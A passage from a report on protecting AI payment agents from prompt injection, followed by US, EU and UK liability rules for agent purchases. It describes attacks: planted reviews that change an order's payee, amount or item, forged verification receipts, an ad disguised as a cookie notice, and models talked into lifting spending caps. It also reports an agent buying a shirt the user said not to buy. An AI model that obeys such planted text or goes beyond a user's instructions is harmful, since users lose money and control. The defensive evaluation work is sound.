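If a planted review tells the agent to also buy a gift card and to send the lamp to another address, the agent will do neither, because the program contains a single payment and takes the address from the user's profile. The attacker can't get around this by rewording the instruction, since the planning model finishes before the agent reads the review.

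However, the quarantined model might follow an instruction to pick the attacker's lamp, which would then determine the seller, price and item. *CaMeLoT* explains that an injection in CaMeL can still change a variable's value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through formal analysis: in an agent with two models, planted text cannot add a call, but without tags it can still influence what a planned call sends.

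The policies are therefore essential for payments. One might reject any price above 40 dollars, and another might reject sellers not on a list. A policy that blocked every payee whose name came from outside text would stop the attack, but it would also block nearly every purchase in which the agent chooses the shop.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how well CaMeL works when several agents share a task. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinating agent and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setting. The table shows the attack success rates. The last column covers multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL.

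| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its result on this test. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. They also ran CaMeL without any security policies. The results therefore show that attackers could rarely add an action, but give little evidence about whether CaMeL would stop them from changing the payee in a payment the user had requested.

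The remaining attacks succeeded because an agent treated outside text passed on by another agent as a user's instructions. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent copied a summary of outside text into its request to a second agent, whose planning model then added an instruction planted in the summary to its plan. The same could happen if a shopping agent pasted a seller's description into a message to a separate agent that pays. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

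Isolation reduces how many tasks an agent can finish. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, the share solved fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points when each agent used CaMeL, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. In *AutoDojo*'s comparison of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

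Part of this drawback arises because CaMeL's planning model plans before it sees any tool's answer. The model must know the format of each answer in advance, so the researchers had to add this information to every tool's description. CaMeL also can't carry out a task whose steps appear only in outside text, such as the to-do list.

ROPE, a newer defence, accepts a sensitive value in a call only if the value traces back to the user. *AutoDojo* found that ROPE reduced the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points and kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request. Four of the six researchers behind that comparison also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

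Agents that pay through a web browser are harder to isolate, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program that covered everything the screen might show. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The isolated agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks.

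The attacker could still influence which branch the program took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent's program included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. A policy can check the payee in a payment call, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and it could close a notice or place an order. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect any protection against such tricks to be probabilistic. Isolation should work better for agents that pay through a merchant's checkout interface.

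CaMeL's interpreter could also contain mistakes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the interpreter's restricted version of Python keeps features that make programs hard to verify, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

### APort Vault and authorisation checks

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested an authorisation check with attacks from a public contest that ran from March to August 2026. Participants competed for up to $6,500 by trying to talk a bank's agent into breaking its payment rules, and produced 4,371 attacks in 1,128 sessions. Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one setting the bank carried out every transfer the model requested, while in the other, ordinary software first checked each transfer against a list of what the agent was allowed to do.

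The contest had five levels. The main results come from three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, with limits of $500 to $2,500 per payment.

| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

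The check reached zero while still letting payments through in more than 25,000 runs. It refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers the models requested, 148 of them because of the recipient. The models requested payments about equally often in both settings, so the difference came from the check rather than from more cautious models.

A count of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero. If none of *n* independent trials fails, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. The 69,297 runs are not independent, because they replay the same attacks on different models, so Uchibeke used the 790 sessions that the attacks came from:

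```text
3 / 790 = 0.38%
```

This is the right count because one effective idea for an attack could produce dozens of failures. A participant could try several versions of an idea in one session, and Uchibeke then replayed each version on up to 14 models, both as a single message and as part of the full conversation. All 140 failures without the check came from attacks in 24 of the 790 sessions, and two sessions accounted for half of them.

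Forged verification receipts caused 112 of the 140 failures. Participants wrote a message that looked like the output of the bank's own tool for verifying recipients, much as the attacker in Akamai's flight demonstration forged a payment record. These attacks came from eight sessions and succeeded against seven models, nearly always when Uchibeke replayed the full conversation. The check stopped them all because it looked up the recipient on its list and ignored any claims of verification in the conversation.

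Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, even without the check. Relying on one of them instead of the check would be risky, because the contest was small and a new attack could work on different models. No attack at these levels succeeded on more than five models, so changing models might defeat a known attack but give little protection against the next one.

A payment to a permitted recipient can still be wrong. At one level, the agent was allowed to pay only one approved account. Without the check, the attacks led to a payment request in 79.4 per cent of runs, nearly always to that account. The rules allowed documented transfers to it, so these payments were not necessarily mistakes. But the attacks came from people trying to get money out of the bank, and the check could not verify whether anyone owed the money. For the same reason, a list of approved shops won't stop an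 agent from paying a false invoice in an approved shop's name or buying the wrong lamp there.

A correct program should always score zero on this test, because the check forbids exactly what the test counts as a failure. The result is evidence that this program was correct across thousands of real requests, which is useful because Mellafe Zuvic found a "not a number" mistake in his own control. At one of the three levels, the tested program also required a confirmation code that the published version of the rules does not enforce.

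The bank was simulated and had only one payment tool. The attackers talked to the agent directly, as a merchant's customers might, rather than planting text in web pages. The check doesn't read the text that persuaded the model, so planted text should make little difference to it, but might have caused more or fewer failures when the agent ran without the check. The test included no honest customers, so it didn't measure how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the check. He has released the results and the scoring code, and the score is based on recorded transfers rather than anyone's judgement, so others can recompute most of his figures.

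The result also depends on who writes the rules. *AutoDojo* tested Progent, which derives its limits from the user's request and updates them as the agent works. When Progent protected the GPT-4o-mini agent, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time. Progent did much better than the filters, but it gives an attacker more to influence than a fixed list does.

### What the user sees before approving

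Many payment products ask the user to approve each order. This can catch mistakes that fixed rules don't cover, if the user gets the right information and reads it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent's request to send the auditor a file looks harmless, but the agent built that file from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen and made 12 decisions.

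| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per group, the difference from showing the full log could be due to chance. The volunteers also knew they were reviewing an agent, so ordinary shoppers might be less attentive. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

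Hossain and colleagues recommend that the screen show the user's own words, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps, and let the user check the evidence. For the lamp, it would quote the request for a lamp under 40 dollars, then show the payee, amount, item and delivery address from the payload. The user would have to confirm again if any of these changed. The screen would also link to the listing and warn the user if the agent had already bought a lamp that day or if the address was new.

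These facts should come from a record that the agent's model cannot edit, because a manipulated model might write a misleading summary. The record must also be complete, because the screen can't warn the user about something the monitor has missed. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 89.2 per cent of violations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should also show whether the user can undo the action. For a stablecoin payment, the screen could show that the transfer is usually final.

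### Inattentive approval

People who face many approval requests tend to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

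A shopper who buys a few things a week will see far fewer approval requests than a programmer, so fatigue should be less of a problem, but it could become serious for agents that make many small payments. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A company should therefore be wary of treating a long record of approvals as a reason to stop asking for them.

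One alternative is to let people set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action and others relied on a model to review it. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, one of which was spending money.

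The group with rules stopped a smaller share of the unwanted actions than either of the other groups, and its share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Users approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

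The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, so fewer interruptions did not lead to better decisions here. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the cause is hard to identify. The agent also exceeded its task on its own, with no attacker trying to make the request look normal. Still, a product that offers rules may protect people better if it encourages them to use "never" where they can.

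### Spending caps

A cap limits the loss even when every other defence has failed and the user has approved the wrong order. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that most of the frontier models in a 2026 test got a user's spending cap lifted, so a cap must be one that the agent cannot change or get changed. A bank, a card network or an authorisation check can enforce it, and so can AP2's signed limits if the user sets them correctly. A prepaid wallet is simpler still, because an attacker can take at most 20 dollars from a wallet that holds 20 dollars and cannot refill automatically.

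A cap should be based on the user's normal spending. Someone who spends about $60 a month through an agent loses little convenience with a monthly cap of $80, while a cap of $500 exposes more than six times as much money. A product might also require approval only for purchases above a certain amount, such as $20. The $3 demand on the fake Python page would then go through without approval, and so could many others like it. A separate limit of $30 a month on purchases made without approval would stop these $3 payments after ten.

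### Four altered fields in one order

Suppose that a planted review changes one field in the order for the $34.50 desk lamp. The table shows what each defence could do.

| Altered field | Training and filters | Isolation | Authorisation check | User approval and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | May catch an obvious instruction but miss a false account number | Prevents an extra payment, but the chosen seller may be dishonest | Rejects a payee who is not on the list | The user may not know the right name; a cap limits the loss |
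| Amount | May miss a false price | Needs a policy that limits the amount | Rejects an amount above the limit or the checkout price | The user can compare the amount with the request; a cap stops large sums |
| Item | May miss false praise for another lamp | The quarantined model still chooses from sellers' text | Can check the number of items, but not whether a lamp is suitable | The user can judge the lamp if the screen describes it fully |
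| Delivery address | May catch an obvious instruction | Takes the address from the profile, out of the review's reach | Rejects an address that is not in the profile | The user will probably notice a strange address if the screen shows it |

The delivery address is the easiest field to protect, because the right value exists before the agent reads any outside text. A gift for a friend needs an exception. The user could type the friend's address into the request, where the planning model can read it safely, and confirm it on a screen the agent does not control.

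Protecting the choice of payee depends on whether anyone can list the legitimate payees in advance. A company that pays the same 30 suppliers can do this easily, but a shopper who wants the best lamp from any shop cannot, and would have to accept any merchant that a payment company has verified. Requiring verification would block payments to an anonymous wallet but not to a dishonest merchant with a genuine account.

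If an altered amount makes the agent pay $38.95 for a lamp listed at $34.50, comparing the payment with the shop's price reveals the error, even though the payment is under the $40 limit. If the seller has raised the listed price to $38.95, the two amounts match and the payment goes through.

An attack that changes the item can pass all four defences. The attacker might falsely write in the review that professional reviewers recommend a worse lamp from the same shop, also priced at $34.50. A filter finds no command in that sentence. The quarantined model picks the worse lamp, the authorisation check finds nothing wrong with the payload, and the user sees a desk lamp for less than $40.

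## Who bears the loss under payment law and card rules

A shopper whose agent buys the wrong lamp, or pays too much for the right one, will probably ask the bank for a refund. The bank will ask whether the shopper authorised the payment, which is different from whether the shopper wanted it. Statute or card rules define what counts as an unauthorised transaction, for which the payer may be entitled to a refund.

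A payment the user didn't intend can still be authorised, because the user gave the agent access to the money. Payment law has long dealt with a similar problem between people. If a man lends his brother a debit card to buy milk and the brother buys a television, the man has a complaint against his brother, but the bank can usually treat the purchase as the man's own. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks see AI agents the same way: "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." Painter is describing the banks' view rather than a court ruling, and how the law applies to agents remains unsettled.

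### Bank accounts and credit cards in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. This definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, a consumer is fully liable when a relative or co-worker with permission to use the card spends more than the consumer allowed.

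This rule is hard to apply to an agent because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could make two arguments that would leave the consumer with the loss. It could argue that the consumer made the payment with a tool, much as people pay through a browser, or that the company running the agent made the payment with an access device the consumer had supplied.

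After a prompt injection, the consumer's best argument is that the attacker initiated the payment. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. But someone who plants a false review only influences the software that can use the card or token, and never obtains either. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade body for American retail banks, raises the question of a compromised agent but does not answer it.

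The classification matters because Regulation E limits a consumer's liability only for unauthorised transfers. A consumer whose card or code is lost or stolen owes at most $50 if he tells the bank within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if he takes longer. If he does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, his liability for later transfers is unlimited. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

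Businesses do not have these protections. If a company's agent wires money to a false supplier, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code usually applies. The company generally bears the loss if its bank accepted the order in good faith after following a commercially reasonable security procedure. An order sent with the company's valid credentials will normally pass such a procedure.

For credit cards, Regulation Z limits liability for unauthorised use to $50, but its definition of authority is broader. A charge is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is allowed to act for the cardholder, and state law determines the details. An agent that presents a valid token issued with the cardholder's approval may well meet this test.

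Regulation Z's commentary is also more generous in one respect, because it treats a transaction as unauthorised if someone initiated it through fraud, even without obtaining the card. A victim of prompt injection may therefore have a better claim with a credit card than with a debit card, but this reading is untested.

Under both regulations, a benefit to the consumer can defeat the claim. The Consumer Bankers Association's paper cites a 2001 Connecticut case, *Citibank v. Gifesman*, in which a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account could not claim that the charges were unauthorised. A shopper who keeps goods that an agent bought by mistake could face the same objection.

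Credit cards also offer some protection for authorised payments. Cardholders can dispute a charge if the merchant did not deliver the goods as agreed. They can sometimes also raise with the card issuer a claim they have against the merchant, such as misrepresentation. Before raising such a claim, they must try to settle it with the merchant. The purchase must also generally have cost more than $50 and taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place.

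### Consent and authentication in Europe

In the European Union, the Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still governs these disputes in late 2026. EU lawmakers have agreed on a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation to replace it. The new framework will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, 2026). Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) puts the likely date in the first half of 2028.

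Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank or other payment provider. The provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. The payer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, and all of it if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the payer denies authorising a payment, a record of the card's use does not necessarily prove that they authorised it.

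PSD2 also requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments. The payer must provide at least two of three things: something they know, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The resulting code works only for one amount and payee, and the payer must be able to see both. The code stops working if an attacker changes the payee after the payer has approved the payment, but if the change happens before the approval screen appears, the payer may approve the wrong payment and create a valid code for it.

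The rule is hard to apply to a human-not-present purchase, because the user may not know the final price or shop when setting the limits. There are exemptions for some small payments, for payees on the user's trusted list and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. If an agent buys different items from different shops each month, its payments would often not qualify.

Another PSD2 rule may help when a merchant takes a payment under an authorisation that did not state the exact amount. The payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund if the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending and the contract terms. This seems to be the closest European rule to a refund for an agent's overspending. However, it covers only payments initiated by or through the payee, and whether an agent's checkout counts may depend on how the merchant collects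 the money.

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 keep most of the same rules in the United Kingdom, with a limit of 35 pounds instead of 50 euros. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, considers an agent with a monthly budget of 100 pounds. The user has approved the budget but no particular purchase, so it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised. The firm suggests regulators could first ask whether the user gave the agent any authority, then whether each payment was within it. A 120-pound payment would fail the second test, but an 80-pound payment would pass even if the purchase was a bad one.

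Britain also requires payment providers to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. The rules cover transfers between UK accounts, not card purchases, and are written for cases in which the criminal deceives the account holder. Pinsent Masons expects that the government or regulators will need to extend them to agents manipulated by prompt injection or misleading product listings. British shoppers who pay by credit card have a separate claim against the lender if the merchant breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods, but only for items priced above £100 and up to £30,000.

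HM Treasury's consultation *Modernising payment services regulation* (July 2026) asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026) notes that the consultation closed on 6 October without any immediate change to the law.

### What the card networks promise

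Card networks can offer more protection than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major networks have adopted zero-liability policies for unauthorised transactions and give cardholders additional chargeback rights. In a chargeback, the card issuer reverses a payment through the network, often at the merchant's expense. These policies alone don't make an agent's mistake an unauthorised transaction.

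American Express has gone further by promising to cover some mistakes by agents. In April 2026, it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which it said would arrive "in the future". According to the terms in *The next generation of commerce*, published by American Express, the protection will apply to US credit cards issued by the company. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it a purchase intent that the cardholder has authenticated. If the purchase differs from that intent, American Express will cover the full amount and other reasonable charges caused by the error.

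The cardholder must first try to return the goods if a return is possible. American Express may reject a claim when the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A claim over a wrong delivery address could therefore qualify if the intent included the right one, but a claim over a poor desk lamp might not if the user asked for one "with good reviews". The protection also doesn't help if a manipulated agent writes the wrong limit into the intent and the user approves it, because the purchase then matches the record.

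Kiplinger says American Express is the only credit card provider that protects against incorrect purchases by agents, and treats this protection as already available. In *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce*, Mastercard promises tokens, strong consumer consent and a traceable record of each transaction. Those measures can help prevent or investigate a bad payment, but they don't guarantee a refund. Visa's published dispute categories include fraud, incorrect amounts, duplicate charges and goods that don't match their description. An honest merchant who charges what the agent agreed to pay has done none of these things.

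### An 80-dollar charge against a 50-dollar limit

Suppose an American user tells an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50, and the agent pays $80. The user reports the charge the same day. Who bears the loss depends partly on where the $50 limit was recorded and who could see it.

If the user paid by credit card and the limit existed only in the conversation, the merchant and the card issuer saw a valid order for $80. The issuer could argue that the agent had apparent authority, and if that argument succeeded, the user would owe the full amount. The argument would be much weaker if a signed limit of $50 had reached the issuer with the order. If the charge counted as unauthorised, the user would owe at most $50 under Regulation Z, and usually nothing under a zero-liability policy. A court might instead divide the charge into an authorised $50 and an unauthorised $30, but this is untested.

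The user's position is much simpler if the checkout showed $50 and the merchant charged $80. That is a billing error, and the user can dispute the extra $30 without explaining what the agent was allowed to do.

With a bank debit, the money has already left the account, and the bank may refuse a refund because the user gave the agent an access device. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate a reported error, and can take longer if it provisionally returns the money. If the merchant collected the payment through the Automated Clearing House, the American network for bank transfers, network rules let the bank return a debit if the amount differs from what the customer authorised. But if the agent agreed to pay $80 on the user's behalf, the bank may conclude that the customer authorised that amount.

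If the agent paid from a stablecoin wallet that the user controls, perhaps no one has to refund the money. No bank or card network can reverse the transfer, so the user must ask the recipient to return it. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address, but a freeze doesn't return them, and an issuer is unlikely to act over an $80 camera.

| Payment method | User's likely loss if the law treats the payment as authorised | User's likely loss if it is unauthorised | Who can reverse the payment |
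|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | $80, unless the issuer has promised to cover agent errors | $0 to $50 | The issuer, through a chargeback |
| Bank debit | $80 | $0 to $50 if reported promptly | The bank, in some cases |
| Stablecoin from the user's own wallet | $80 | Probably $80 | Only the recipient |

The table assumes that the user returns the camera or never receives it, and that the merchant has not yet refunded the payment. A voluntary refund would solve the problem with any of the three payment methods, but a dishonest merchant is unlikely to give one, so the ability to reverse a payment matters.

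The law on stablecoins is also uncertain. In *Rider v. Uphold* (2023), a federal court in New York held that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to interpret the Act as covering stablecoin payments, but withdrew the proposal that May. The Act places duties on financial institutions, so even if it covers stablecoin payments, a user who has sole control of the wallet may have no institution to claim against.

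In the UK, HM Treasury says stablecoins "are not currently regulated for the purposes of payment transactions", but the government plans to bring some UK-issued stablecoins under its payment rules. According to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*, the EU's new regulation will cover only some payments made with a certain type of crypto-asset.

### The six banks' warning

An agent could reduce its user's protection by choosing the cheaper way to pay. Six banks raised this risk on 22 September 2026, when they published principles for agents in commerce. The six were NatWest, ING, Capital One, Bank of America, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Reuters reports in *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, published in The Straits Times, that the banks also warned about agents that ask customers for card details and type them directly into websites.

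According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks described an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and complained that dispute processes leave out some of the parties. For example, a card dispute usually involves the cardholder, the issuer, the merchant and the merchant's bank. The company that runs the agent may have no formal part in the dispute, even if it caused the error and holds the only record of the user's instructions.

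The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction and to be more open about how agents make decisions. They have an interest in keeping payments on cards and bank accounts, where they earn fees and hold the customer relationship, but the camera example shows that their concern about weaker payment methods is well founded.

Merchants are uncertain too. For its *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the Payments Association, a British trade body, asked 100 senior managers at online retailers who would be liable for a disputed 2,000-pound purchase by an agent. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* reports that 24 per cent said it would depend on the case.

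### Signed records and the latest instruction

Signed records should make some of these disputes easier to settle. If the camera buyer's mandate contains a 50-dollar limit, an 80-dollar payment clearly exceeds it, and the bank does not have to rely on the user's memory or on an explanation from the agent's model, which might be wrong. American Express plans to use the authenticated intent and the contents of the cart when it investigates disputes. In Help Net Security, Kossmann argues that records must also show how the agent used its authority over time, because a permission can remain valid long after the user has changed his mind.

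Records can also count against the user. The signed $80 mandate in Aviv and colleagues' camera demonstration would help the bank prove authorisation, even though the user had asked to spend no more than $50. To show the manipulation, the user would need the original request and the merchant's text as well as the mandate. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to keep the instructions they gave the agent, along with receipts, spending limits and purchase approvals.

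A stronger objection is that a record of the agent's authority to pay doesn't show whether the agent followed the user's latest instruction. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate without showing that the charge broke the user's instruction.

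Luitel proposes giving each task its own reference number, which would appear in the records of every company involved. The agent's provider would turn the request into limits, have the user approve them and sign them together with the reference. The retailer would check those limits before accepting an order, so "do not buy" would stop the purchase at checkout. The provider would also keep the user's original words so that an investigator could check whether the limits matched them.

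AP2's mandates already do part of this, and giving them a short lifetime reduces the risk that a permission will outlast the user's wishes. But if a user approves a mandate on Monday and tells the agent on Tuesday not to buy, a merchant who sees only the mandate will still accept the order. Luitel also points out that AP2 does not specify who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its records.

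The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority. Luitel criticizes the bill for not expressly requiring companies to link their records from the user's instruction to the final payment.

### A false statement and a wrong payment

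Liability for a chatbot's false statement is decided under different rules. Moffatt, the passenger misled by Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, had authorised the payment for his tickets, and this was not in dispute. His claim was against the airline for negligent misrepresentation. In such a claim, a customer generally has to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

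Victims of unauthorised payments can claim from their bank or card issuer even if it did nothing wrong, and they usually don't have to show that anyone was careless. The law also sets deadlines and limits their losses. This is a considerable advantage over suing for misrepresentation, but they lose it if the payment counts as authorised.

The user may then have to claim against the company that supplied the agent. American lawyers disagree about whether the law of agency, which requires human agents to be loyal to the person they represent, applies to software. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that participants at its 2025 symposium thought consumers might have claims in negligence or product liability, but doubted that many would pursue small claims, because of the cost and because many online services require arbitration and restrict class actions. A user who has overpaid by $30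 is therefore unlikely to pursue a claim if the card issuer refuses a refund.
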